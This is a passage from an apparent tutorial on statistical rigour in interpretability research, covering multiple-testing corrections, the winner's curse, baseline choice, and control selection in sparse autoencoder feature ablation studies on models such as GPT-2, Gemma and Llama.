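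Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted only the features of layer 8 in their correction. They chose that layer because earlier work placed the relevant attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in later layers, and because Neuronpedia covers it well. Counting one layer is fair because neither reason depends on the results. If they had searched all twelve layers and reported the best result, they would have had to correct for 294,912 tests, with a threshold of 0.00000017.

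They could also have made the family smaller by dropping features that were silent on all 300 prompts. Such features can't differ between failures and successes, and a researcher can identify them without knowing which prompts failed. If only 2,000 features had fired on any prompt, the number of standard errors needed would fall from 4.75 to about 4.2, and the power in the earlier example would rise from 4% to 11%. Dropping features *because* they show little difference between failures and successes would not be legitimate, since that uses the test's result to decide which tests to count.

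The correction also depends on how the tests combine into a decision. In Schultzberg's experiments, a change must improve at least one success measurement and must not harm any of several others. Only the success measurements need a Bonferroni correction, because each one adds a chance of wrongly adopting the change, while each safety check makes adoption harder. With two success measurements and ten safety checks, the threshold for each success measurement is 0.025, rather than the 0.004 that correcting for all twelve would give.

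The same logic applies to ablations. If a researcher calls a feature necessary when it passes under at least one of three forms of ablation, each test needs a threshold of 0.05/3. Requiring the feature to pass under all three is harder to satisfy, but each test can stay at 0.05, because if the claim is false, at least one of the null hypotheses is true, and the feature passes that test at most 5% of the time.

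Sometimes there is more than one defensible way to group tests into a family, and it helps to declare the choice before seeing the results. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* corrects sixteen main tests together (two software backends, two models and four datasets) and treats its many variations of the scoring formula as secondary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* treats its nine combinations of model and layer as one family. *The Tangled Web They Weave* corrects separately at each dimension of its structures, so its 5% guarantee applies to each dimension, and the chance of at least one false positive across four dimensions could be as high as 20%.

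### When new data allow a smaller family

Suppose a researcher searches all 24,576 features on one body of text, keeps the best ten and tests only those on another. The second stage is a family of ten tests, with a threshold of 0.005, however many features the first stage covered. This works only if the two texts are independent and the researcher did not use the second to choose the features, the layer or the measure. If the researcher changes the method after a disappointing result and tests again on the same text, the new tests also count towards the family.

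Splitting a fixed amount of data can still reduce the chance of finding an effect. An effect of three standard errors in the full data is about 2.1 standard errors in each half. If the researcher ranks features in the first half by the same noisy measure, and no other feature has an effect, this feature makes the top ten only about 8% of the time. When the top ten are tested in the second half, a feature with this effect passes 25% of the time. The overall chance is 0.08 × 0.25, or 2%, compared with 4% for testing the whole dictionary on all the data.

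New data help more when the first stage uses different and better evidence. In the Pythia experiment, the researchers chose features by how often they fired before a token, which requires no ablation and predicts the ablation's effect reasonably well. A good candidate then has a high chance of reaching the second stage, so the smaller family of tests helps. New data also help more when the researcher can collect more text for the second stage instead of dividing the existing text.

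### Why the largest effects are overestimates

New data also help avoid inflated estimates. A feature is more likely to pass a threshold when chance has pushed its estimate up, so the estimates that pass are too large on average. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) warn of this "winner's curse" in methods that pick out the most influential parts of a model's input. Their paper, *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, was an early attempt to treat interpretability as a multiple-testing problem.

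A stricter correction makes the bias worse. When the feature with a true effect of three standard errors passes a single test at 0.05, its estimate averages 3.3 standard errors. The average rises to 3.7 when it passes a Bonferroni threshold for ten tests, and to 5.2, or 72% too high, for 24,576 tests. The correction makes a reported effect less likely to be a false positive, but the estimated size of a real effect that only just passes will be much too large.

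Wider intervals show some of this uncertainty. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends giving both the plain estimate and a Bonferroni-corrected interval when a researcher has scanned many components and picked the best. For a feature with an estimate of 3.2 standard errors, the ordinary 95% interval is 1.2 to 5.2, and the interval corrected for ten features is 0.4 to 6.0. Schultzberg points out that Holm's method has no equally simple interval for its significant results. The Bonferroni interval is still centred on an estimate that is probably too high, and correcting that requires a fresh measurement.

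The GPT-2 audit may contain a mild example. Moghadasi and Ghaderi noticed the problem with "keys" in the first set of prompts, which had a failure rate of 93.3%. That was the highest of the five sets, and the average was 85.2%. The effect is real, but the first measurement was probably a little too large.

### What a correction cannot repair

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time tested a great many spots in its brain without correcting for multiple comparisons, and found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

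*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then looked for correlations between its activations and the sentiment of each sentence. Several combinations of layer and direction reached p < 0.05. This is the easy case, because the correlations are weak and the researchers don't expect them to survive a Bonferroni correction.

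In the harder case, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences to predict sentiment from each layer of the trained BERT. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. They then gave BERT new random weights twenty times and trained the same probes on those networks. The probes on the trained BERT did not do significantly better than the probes on the random networks at any layer. Random layers scramble the words of a sentence but don't erase them, so a probe can presumably still learn that "excellent" goes with praise.

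Correcting for multiple tests does not fix a comparison with the wrong baseline. Suppose a probe on a random network gets 65% of 1,000 balanced sentences right. That is 9.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²¹, and it would remain significant after a correction for a million tests. Guessing is the wrong baseline for a claim about what BERT learned, because a probe on a random network beats it too. More data would only make the p-value smaller.

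The random networks are a better comparison, but twenty are too few for a firm conclusion. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, as with Hoang and colleagues' twenty control sets. A result could only remain significant after a Bonferroni correction across twelve layers if there were at least 239 random networks. The paper also tested part-of-speech tagging, where the middle layers did beat the random networks, but with twenty draws that result can't remain significant after the correction either.

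The choice of what to randomise also matters. To test whether Pythia-160M represents where places are, the researchers compared it with a control that kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later parts of the network. The trained model's final layers did better than this control, which supports the claim that the later layers add something to the embeddings. A comparison with a fully random network could not have shown this.

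Ablation studies can also test the wrong null hypothesis. Burns and colleagues point out that the obvious one, that removing the feature has no effect, is almost always false in a neural network, because the output depends on every input and any change will move it at least slightly. With enough text, even a trivial effect of an active feature becomes significant after any correction. They instead compare the observed output with the outputs they get after replacing part of the input with plausible alternatives. Matched controls similarly compare the damage from removing a feature with the damage from removing something else.

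*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* notes that no adjustment of p-values "changes what the test is a test of", and even a good comparison doesn't help if the ablation fails to remove what it is supposed to remove. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) ablated the direction that a probe used to read a quantity, such as how deeply a bracket is nested, and then trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked; in one case, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. If such an ablation changes the model's performance, that shows the model relied on the direction, but not whether it needed the quantity. When Jiang removed directions one after another until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by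 less than 3%.

The GPT-2 audit tested the null hypothesis that a feature is equally active on failed and successful prompts. This was false for feature 17,491, but only because "keys" prompts mostly fail. A better null hypothesis would be that the feature has no relation to failure among prompts with the same object. A researcher could test this by shuffling the labels "failed" and "successful" within each object. The feature was almost inactive on the other seven objects, so nearly all the evidence would have to come from the 45 "keys" prompts, of which only three succeeded. There are 14,190 ways to choose three prompts from 45, so those prompts alone can't give a p-value below about 0.00007, which is 35 times the Bonferroni threshold for the whole dictionary.

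## Single-token features in 208 layers: significance and size of effect

The catalogue label for feature 17,491, the marker for "keys", was misleading, but features that fire on a single vocabulary item are easier to study because there is less doubt about what they stand for. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues ablated such features in seven combinations of model and autoencoder, covering 208 layers. In 178 layers, this lowered the logit of the feature's own token significantly more than ablating control features did. But the median drop was less than 0.03 in six of the seven combinations, and most controls were probably inactive where the researchers tested them.

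### Finding single-token features

One feature in GPT-2 Small fires on "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular", which together make up about 0.009% of tokens. According to *Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases*, autoencoders learn such features because single words and word pairs recur in training text far more often than any specific longer context. These features are useful in ablation studies because the researcher knows which output to watch and can compare two dictionaries by finding the "triangle" feature in each, without judging whether two labels mean the same thing.

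Cho and colleagues used two methods to find them. The first looks at the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly and computes

gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations. A feature qualifies if the gap ratio is at least 0.3, at least 60% of the 20 tokens are forms of one word, and that word is complete rather than a fragment.

The ablation experiments use the second method, which compares a feature's decoder direction with the input embedding of every token and takes the token with the highest cosine similarity as the target. It does not use activations. The feature qualifies if that similarity exceeds 0.2 and the gap ratio of the two highest similarities is in the top 1% for the layer.

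Every layer has a top 1%, so this method can select candidates even in a layer that has no true single-token features. It also can't select more than 1%. Cho and colleagues report that between 0.92% and 0.99% of features are single-token features in each of six autoencoder designs of the same size, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and conclude that the design makes little difference there. The 1% ceiling is enough to explain why the six percentages are so close.

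The second method also doesn't require a feature to fire only on its target. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 2,872 selected features fired on their token at least once in 4,096 sequences, but this is a weak check. In later layers, a feature may fire before its token. One feature selected for "al" in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B has the catalogue label "the word et", presumably because "al" follows "et" in citations.

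### The ablation and the main result

Cho and colleagues ran the models on 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens. Wherever a selected feature fired, they subtracted its contribution and recorded the change in the target token's logit. They averaged this change over the positions where the feature fired, so firing more often does not by itself raise the measured effect. They skipped features that fired fewer than five times.

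The model's output at each position is a prediction of the *next* token. For a feature that fires on "triangle", the test therefore measures whether ablation makes the model less likely to output "triangle" twice in a row, which is rarely the right prediction. A lower logit shows that the feature contributes to the output, not that it is necessary. For the feature that fires on "et" and has "al" as its target, the test comes closer to measuring necessity.

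In each layer, a one-sided Mann–Whitney test ranks the selected features and the controls together by their change in logit and checks whether the selected features tend to have more negative values.

| Model | Autoencoders | Significant layers | Median change, features | Median change, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
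| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

GemmaScope and LlamaScope are public collections of autoencoders for the Gemma and Llama models. A significant result for a layer means that its selected features, as a group, tend to have larger effects than the controls, though some of them may have no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablation lowered the target's logit for 88.3% of the selected features.

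### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

With 208 tests at the 5% level, about ten would be significant even if no layer had an effect. Cho and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg method (1995) rather than a Bonferroni or Holm correction. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × q/m, where q is the chosen rate. The last p-value at or below its threshold marks the cut-off, and every result up to that rank is significant. For ten tests and q = 0.05:

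| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0058 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.0220 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.1500 | 0.030 | no |

If the p-values of the remaining four results are also above their thresholds, the first five results are significant, including the fourth, which missed its own threshold. Holm's correction would have stopped after the third.

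It is easiest to see why this works when the tests are independent. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, about m₀ × kq/m of their p-values will fall below the cut-off by chance. Dividing by the k results declared significant gives a false share of m₀q/m, which is at most q.

At a rate of 5%, at most about nine of the 178 significant layers would be false positives on average. The guarantee is usually conservative when most effects are real. If 40 of the 208 layers had no effect, the expected false share would be 40/208 × 5%, or about 1%, which is fewer than two layers. These figures are averages over hypothetical repetitions of the study. In any one repetition the false share could be higher, and the procedure doesn't identify which results are false.

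The correction also controls the error rate across the whole list, not within parts of it. Because so many layers had very small p-values, the cut-off at rank 178 is 178 × 0.05/208 = 0.043, close to the uncorrected 0.05. Nine of the 26 layers in Gemma-3-1B with GemmaScope are significant, but only seven would be if they were corrected alone, without the strong results elsewhere. Under Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00024, 49 of the 102 layers tested in the two smaller Gemma models would be significant, down from 77.

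The guarantee requires two conditions. The first is that the tests are independent or have certain forms of positive dependence, in which low p-values tend to occur together. Tests of neighbouring layers in one model, run on the same text, plausibly meet this condition, but this is hard to prove. With no assumption about dependence, the guaranteed rate is q × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which is about 30% for 208 tests at q = 0.05. To guarantee 5%, the researcher would have to run the procedure with q = 0.0085.

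The second condition is that each p-value is valid on its own. The Mann–Whitney test treats every feature and every control as an independent observation, but the controls for one feature share its positions and its target token. In a smaller analysis of nine layers, Cho and colleagues reduced each feature and its controls to a single comparison, and the same eight layers stayed significant. This is reassuring, but it covers only nine of the 208 layers.

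### What the controls rule out

Ablating a strongly active feature makes a large edit, which might lower the target's logit regardless of what the feature represents. To rule this out, Cho and colleagues drew random controls from the same dictionary whose average activation when firing was within a factor of two of the selected feature's. Their appendix lists five controls per feature, and the published totals match this except for Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, which has 7,878 controls for 2,626 features, or three each.

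Cho and colleagues measured each control at the positions where the selected feature fires, but they don't state that the controls were active at any of them. At a firing rate of 0.009%, the GPT-2 "triangle" feature would fire about 47 times in a text of this length. A control that fires on 0.5% of tokens, independently of "triangle", would have a 79% chance of being inactive at all 47 positions, and ablating it would then change nothing.

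The results fit this explanation. Where the controls' median drop isn't zero to five decimal places, the features' median drop is 8 to 312 times as large. If a control had the same effect per firing as a feature but fired at only one in 200 of the tested positions, its average effect would be 200 times smaller. The appendix describes the controls as "causally inert", which any feature is bound to be when it isn't firing.

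Cho and colleagues didn't match firing rates, and matching them would have made this worse. A control as rare as the "triangle" feature would almost certainly never fire at the 47 positions. The experiment needs controls that fire at the same positions, or edits of equal length along the control's direction, as suggested above for the Pythia experiment.

A further analysis sorts the features of Gemma-2-2B into quartiles by activation strength. Even in the weakest quartile, the selected features lowered the logit more than the controls, so the result doesn't come only from a few very strong features. But if most controls were inactive, this analysis compares a small edit with no edit. It doesn't show that editing the selected features lowers the logit more than other edits of the same size.

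The third set of controls accounts for the alignment between a selected feature's decoder direction and its target's input embedding. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so near the end of the network, subtracting a vector that points towards the embedding of "triangle" lowers the logit of "triangle" almost by definition. Cho and colleagues therefore looked for unselected features whose decoder directions had a cosine with the target's embedding within 0.02 of the selected feature's.

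Only 315 of the 2,950 controls they ablated in five layers of Gemma-2-2B were that close. The main comparison is between those 315 and all 590 selected features, including the ones without a close match. The features without a close match are probably those with the highest alignment, so the two groups may still differ in average alignment.

For the rest they used the five nearest features available, and the match was often poor, with a median gap in cosine of 0.18 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B. The average changes in logit were:

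| Model and layer | Selected features | Nearest controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 1 | −0.009 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | −0.012 | +0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | −0.140 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | −0.510 | −0.221 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | −0.974 | −0.337 |
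| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 |

The difference is significant in every row except layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B. In the later Gemma layers the controls have very little effect, which is good evidence against a purely geometric explanation, at least if those controls were active. In Llama the controls have 35% to 69% of the selected features' effect, even though they are much less aligned with the target. Perhaps many of them also fire on the target token, which would make them the strictest controls in the study. The gap in Llama might be smaller with more closely matched controls.

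Cho and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.024) between a control's alignment and its effect in Gemma-2-2B, and took this as evidence against the geometric explanation. But if most of these controls were silent, their effects would be near zero at any alignment.

### Significance and size

In the comparison with the 315 closely aligned controls, the p-value is 6.1 × 10⁻²⁰, although the median changes in logit noted earlier are only −0.0032 and +0.00004. A drop of 0.0032 multiplies the token's odds by 0.9968, so a probability of 10% would fall to about 9.97%.

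Cho and colleagues also report a *rank-biserial correlation* of 0.37. This is the share of all pairs of one selected feature and one control in which the selected feature has the more negative change, minus the share in which the control does. The selected feature does more damage in about 68.5% of pairs and the control in 31.5%. A value of 0 means that neither group tends to do more damage, and 1 means that every selected feature does more damage than every control.

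The p-value depends on both this correlation and the sample size. If the two groups did not differ, the correlation would vary around zero with a standard error of

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (3n₁n₂)]

With 590 features and 315 controls, the standard error is 0.040, so the correlation of 0.37 is about nine standard errors from zero. With 30 features and 16 controls, the standard error would be 0.18, and the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.02.

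Almost any difference can be significant in a large enough study, because the standard error shrinks as the groups grow. With about 720 features and as many controls, a correlation of 0.05 would reach p = 0.05 on a one-sided test, even though the feature would do more damage than the control in only 52.5% of pairs. With 18,000 in each group, a correlation of 0.01 would be enough.

Sample size doesn't fully explain the result, since a correlation of 0.37 indicates a fairly consistent difference. But neither the p-value nor the correlation measures how large that difference is. The Mann–Whitney test uses only ranks, so both would be the same if every change in logit were a thousand times smaller. We have to look at the logits themselves to learn whether an effect matters.

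Counting significant layers hides large differences in effect size. Llama-3.1-8B has 31 significant layers out of 32 and DeepSeek-R1-8B has 28, but the median drop is 120 times as large in Llama. In Gemma-2-9B, layers 8 and 39 are both significant, but the average drop is 0.006 in layer 8 and 0.616 in layer 39.

Many of the medians are also much smaller than the averages, because a minority of features have most of the effect. Across 26,594 features in six models, ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 (a change of about 10% in the odds) for 58% of features for numbers, 38% for function words such as "the", and 13% for ordinary nouns. These shares are a better guide to whether a particular feature matters than the count of 178 is.

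### The choice of autoencoder

Cho and colleagues tested Gemma-3-1B with two sets of autoencoders, which allows a direct comparison. GemmaScope uses JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. The other set, from an independent researcher, uses BatchTopK, the batch-wise version of TopK. The test was significant in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope and 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. The BatchTopK autoencoders supplied fewer selected features per layer, so larger samples don't explain the extra significant layers.

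For a single token, the effect of ablation can differ even more between dictionaries. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature for "al" lowers that token's logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK, so a claim that the model needs its "al" feature would have to specify the dictionary.

The activation function alone doesn't explain the difference. Cho and colleagues compared 142 pairs of features, matched by target token, from TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders of equal size for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, and the JumpReLU features did more damage. In a similar comparison of 627 pairs from many layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, the BatchTopK features did more damage than the GemmaScope ones. The remaining candidates are the training data, the dictionary size and other details of training.

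In TopK autoencoders, ablating a single-token feature had less effect when more features were active on each token. It lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 with 25 active features per token and 0.036 with 100, presumably because each feature carries less when the same information is spread over more of them. In JumpReLU autoencoders, changing the average number of active features from 14 to 95 made almost no difference.

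The paper's abstract also reports that the model relies on GemmaScope and BatchTopK features, while LlamaScope features are "locally redundant". It presents this as a contrast on the same base model, but no ablation experiment uses LlamaScope on a Gemma model or the other sets on a Llama model, so the difference could come from the models.

The evidence for redundancy is also weak. Cho and colleagues apply the model's final scoring step to the edited layer's activations and check whether the target's rank stays within twice its original value. It did for 98% of the features in Llama-3.1-8B, although that model had the largest median logit drop. Other features may have compensated, but a token can pass this test without any compensation. A token with a large lead can lose 0.4 logits and stay first, and a token ranked 5,000th can fall to 10,000th and still count as recovered.

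Another reported difference shrinks when the detection method changes. Single-token features are 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B with GemmaScope as in Llama-3.1-8B with LlamaScope when they are detected from activations, but only about twice as common when they are detected from decoder directions (about 0.55% versus 0.27%). *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, apparently an earlier version of the study, gives the ratio of 46 for layer 0 alone. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that converting the LlamaScope autoencoders from TopK to JumpReLU altered their activations, which affects only the activation-based method.

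The effect of depth also differs between models. In the Gemma models, the logit drop generally grows towards the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop is largest in layer 1, at 1.83, and is only 0.11 in layer 30. This may be because Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices to embed tokens and compute logits, so it lacks the direct route from a token's embedding to its own logit.

### Other random seeds

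Two autoencoders with the same data, design and training settings can still differ, because training starts from random values. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether ablations give the same result with a different random seed. Li used two models that process images, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five autoencoders in each of three settings.

Li paired each feature with one in another autoencoder so that the decoder directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Ablating a feature and, separately, its partner gives two changes in the model's output. Their disagreement is

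error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed with all four partners, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
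| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

As a control, Li took 512 of the pairs in each setting and swapped partners among their features. On new images, 54, 230 and 356 of the original pairs passed in the three settings, and none of the swapped pairs did. This shows that the test isn't lenient, although swapped partners would often fail simply because they fire on different parts of the images.

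Similar directions are not enough for a pair to pass. Li copied each autoencoder and shuffled the weights that determine when each feature fires, leaving the decoder directions unchanged. None of the 640 pairs between originals and copies passed. The failures were not mainly due to the second autoencoder splitting one feature into several. When Li replaced the partner with a fitted combination of all the second autoencoder's features, the number of passing pairs rose only to 345, 1,104 and 1,852.

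We don't know whether the shares would be similar in language models, but their dictionaries also vary with the seed. On one measure in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), agreement between GPT-2 Small dictionaries from different seeds is 0.86 for ReLU autoencoders, 0.79 for TopK and 0.69 for the Matryoshka design. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Li's least reproducible setting also had the most active features per token, 552 on average.

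Matching controls on firing rate does little to match them on stability. In the same study, a classifier that used only firing rate predicted which features were stable with an AUC of 0.610, compared with 0.869 for one that used six statistics. A stable feature and its rate-matched control may therefore differ in how well they would reappear in another dictionary.

The seed can also change the result of an intervention study. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) repeated one steering experiment with 15 dictionaries for a model of astronomical images. Vectors built from selected features beat random vectors of the same length with all 15. They beat a simple baseline, the difference between two average activations, with only some of the dictionaries, and the variation between seeds was larger than the claimed advantage. Similar variation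 could change which layers count among the 178 in the study of single-token features. Retraining the dictionaries with new seeds would show how much that set changes, and because each feature has a known target token, a researcher could use the token to find the feature's counterpart in the new dictionary.

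## Rare features in Gemma: a comparison whose sign changed

Cho and colleagues chose controls with similar activation strength to rule out an effect of edit size alone. Valentin Noël's *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* gives an example from a small Gemma model in which accounting for edit size reverses the conclusion. The rare features of a trained dictionary seemed to matter less than those of an untrained one when Noël matched features on firing rate alone, but more when Noël divided each effect by the size of the edit.

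### Two results from the same features

Noël sorted the features of a trained dictionary by firing rate, took the rarest tenth, and compared it with a tenth that had matching firing rates from a dictionary of random, untrained directions. The samples contained 40 features from the trained dictionary and 35 from the random one. Noël ablated each feature where it fires and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after.

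Noël compared the groups with the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which divides the effect of each feature in the first group by the effect of each feature in the second and takes the median of the ratios. Here there are 40 × 35 = 1,400 ratios. If the effects are 1, 2 and 6 in the first group and 2 and 4 in the second, the six ratios are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, and the estimate is 0.75. The estimator suits the Mann–Whitney test because the test uses the same pairs, counting those in which the first group's feature has the larger effect. Noël had first reported the test with a ratio of the two groups' medians, whose interval seemed to contradict the test's p-value.

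A median is also safer than a mean here because a few features have very large effects. In one of Noël's comparisons, removing a single feature out of 240 reduced the ratio of the groups' variances from 42 to 7 but did not change the ratio of their medians.

| Measure | Trained ÷ untrained | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 | 0.039 |
| KL divergence ÷ edit size | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 | 0.011 |

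Both intervals exclude 1, so a researcher who computed only one of these ratios could have published either conclusion, depending on which ratio they chose. With a Bonferroni correction for two tests, the threshold is 0.025 and only the second passes. The ratios suggest that the trained features' edits were typically about 40% as long as the untrained features' edits (0.683/1.687). This figure is rough because medians of ratios don't divide exactly.

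Noël concludes that magnitude explains the apparent effect of frequency, and that firing rate does not predict the size of the effect in either dictionary once edit size is taken into account. The appendix gives no correlation to support this, but another result in the paper is consistent with it. In samples of 240 features drawn without regard to firing rate, trained features had 2.1 to 2.3 times the effect of untrained ones per unit of edit. The figure of 1.687 for rare features has a wide interval and is compatible with that range, so rare features may just have the advantage that trained features generally have over untrained ones.

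The study measures how much the output changes, which doesn't establish that a feature is necessary. In another of its analyses, ablating a feature raised the probability of the model's preferred token in 46% of measurements.

### Three ways to deal with edit size

Firing rate doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires, so two features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens can have typical edits of length 4 and 10. Within one dictionary, firing rate and edit size tend to rise together. In Noël's data, the median edit length was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth. Matching on firing rate therefore removes some of the difference in edit size between features from the same dictionary, but it may remove none between features from different dictionaries, since each dictionary has its own scale of activations.

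One option is to match on edit size as well. This requires no assumption about how effects grow with the edit, but the two groups must overlap in edit size. Strong features with no equally strong controls drop out, and the result covers only the features that remain. The match also has to be fairly close. Cho and colleagues allowed a factor of two in average activation. If effects grow with the square of the edit, two equally potent features could then differ fourfold in effect.

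Another option is to divide the effect by the edit size, as Noël did. Division uses every feature, but it presumes that effects grow in proportion to the edit. Suppose a feature with an edit of 4 and a control with an edit of 10 are equally potent, in the sense that edits of the same length would have the same effect:

| Effect of an edit of length s | Feature (s = 4) | Control (s = 10) | Ratio | Ratio after dividing by s |
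|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × s | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 × s² | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 × √s | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.63 | 1.58 |

Division gives the right answer only in the first row. It corrects too little in the second row, so the feature still looks weaker than the control, and too much in the third, so the feature looks stronger.

The second row applies to small edits when the measure is KL divergence. The divergence is zero when there is no edit and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there. Near a smooth minimum, a function grows with the square of the distance. Larger edits may follow a different curve.

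If effects grow as the edit size to the power k, and the trained features' edits were about 40% as long, the corrected ratio for Noël's result is roughly 0.683/0.405ᵏ. That gives 1.07 for k = 0.5, 1.69 for k = 1 and 4.2 for k = 2. The ratio exceeds 1 whenever k is above about 0.42, so the change of sign doesn't require effects to be exactly proportional to edit size, but the size of the trained features' advantage depends heavily on k.

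A researcher can estimate k by subtracting half of a feature's contribution, then all of it, and comparing the effects. Guo and colleagues ran a similar test for steering. They added and subtracted a vector along a feature's direction and compared the effect on the answer's log-probability with a straight-line prediction from the gradient. When the vector was as long as the feature's maximum activation, the effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted value for 4% to 24% of the features they had selected by a statistical score, depending on the model. At five times that length, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. Proportionality is therefore a fair approximation for log-probabilities at ordinary edit sizes but not at large ones. The test misses some nonlinearity, because combining the two directions cancels any curvature that affects both equally.

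Dividing by edit size doesn't always reverse a result. Guo and colleagues also compared sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient with sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Ablating the gradient-chosen sets had larger effects, both before and after dividing by edit size.

The remaining option is to stratify, which means comparing features with controls only within bands of edit size, such as 2 to 4 and 4 to 8, and then combining the results. This assumes only that differences within a band are too small to matter, but it needs more data. With five bands of equal size, each would have about eight trained and seven untrained features from Noël's samples, and a band with only one group would provide no comparison.

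Equal length may also not be enough. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that an apparent advantage under matched total edit size reversed in one model once they applied the baseline at the same layer.

### Control sets with the same total edit

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched whole sets of features on edit size. They asked whether chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, uses the same features as a direct answer. They identified the features that were active at the answer position both with and without the written reasoning, ablated these shared features in the direct run, and measured the drop in the probability of the answer.

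For the controls, they took features that were active in the direct run but not shared. They added these in random order until the combined edit was about as long as the shared set's. Measuring the combined vector takes account of the angles between the features' directions, which matching features one by one does not. Every control was also active at the tested position, so none of the edits was empty. The table gives results for LogiQA, a set of logic questions, averaged over layers:

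| Model | Shared features, of all active | Drop: shared set | Drop: edit-matched set | Drop: strongest features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 of 17.6 | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9 of 100 | 0.512 | 0.110 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 of 100 | 0.642 | 0.141 | 0.678 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.6 of 68.2 | 0.197 | 0.021 | 0.222 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.7 of 93.1 | 0.356 | 0.052 | 0.378 |

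The last column shows the effect of ablating the most strongly active features, with the same number of features as the shared set. Ablating the shared set had a larger effect than ablating the edit-matched set in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't due to the magnitude of the ablation.

This conclusion depends on whether the controls reached the target length, which seems unlikely for Llama. On average, only 4.2 active features remained outside the shared set, and they would have had to produce an edit as long as that of 13.4 shared features. The shared features are probably also stronger, because ablating them had nearly the same effect as ablating the strongest features. Another control was meant to contain as many features as the shared set, but too few were left. It reduced the probability by 0.068, almost the same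 as the 0.065 for the edit-matched set, as we would expect if both sets contained nearly all the leftover features. The method description gives neither the matching tolerance nor the edit lengths that the control sets reached. The match is more plausible for the Qwen models, which had about 40 or more features left over.

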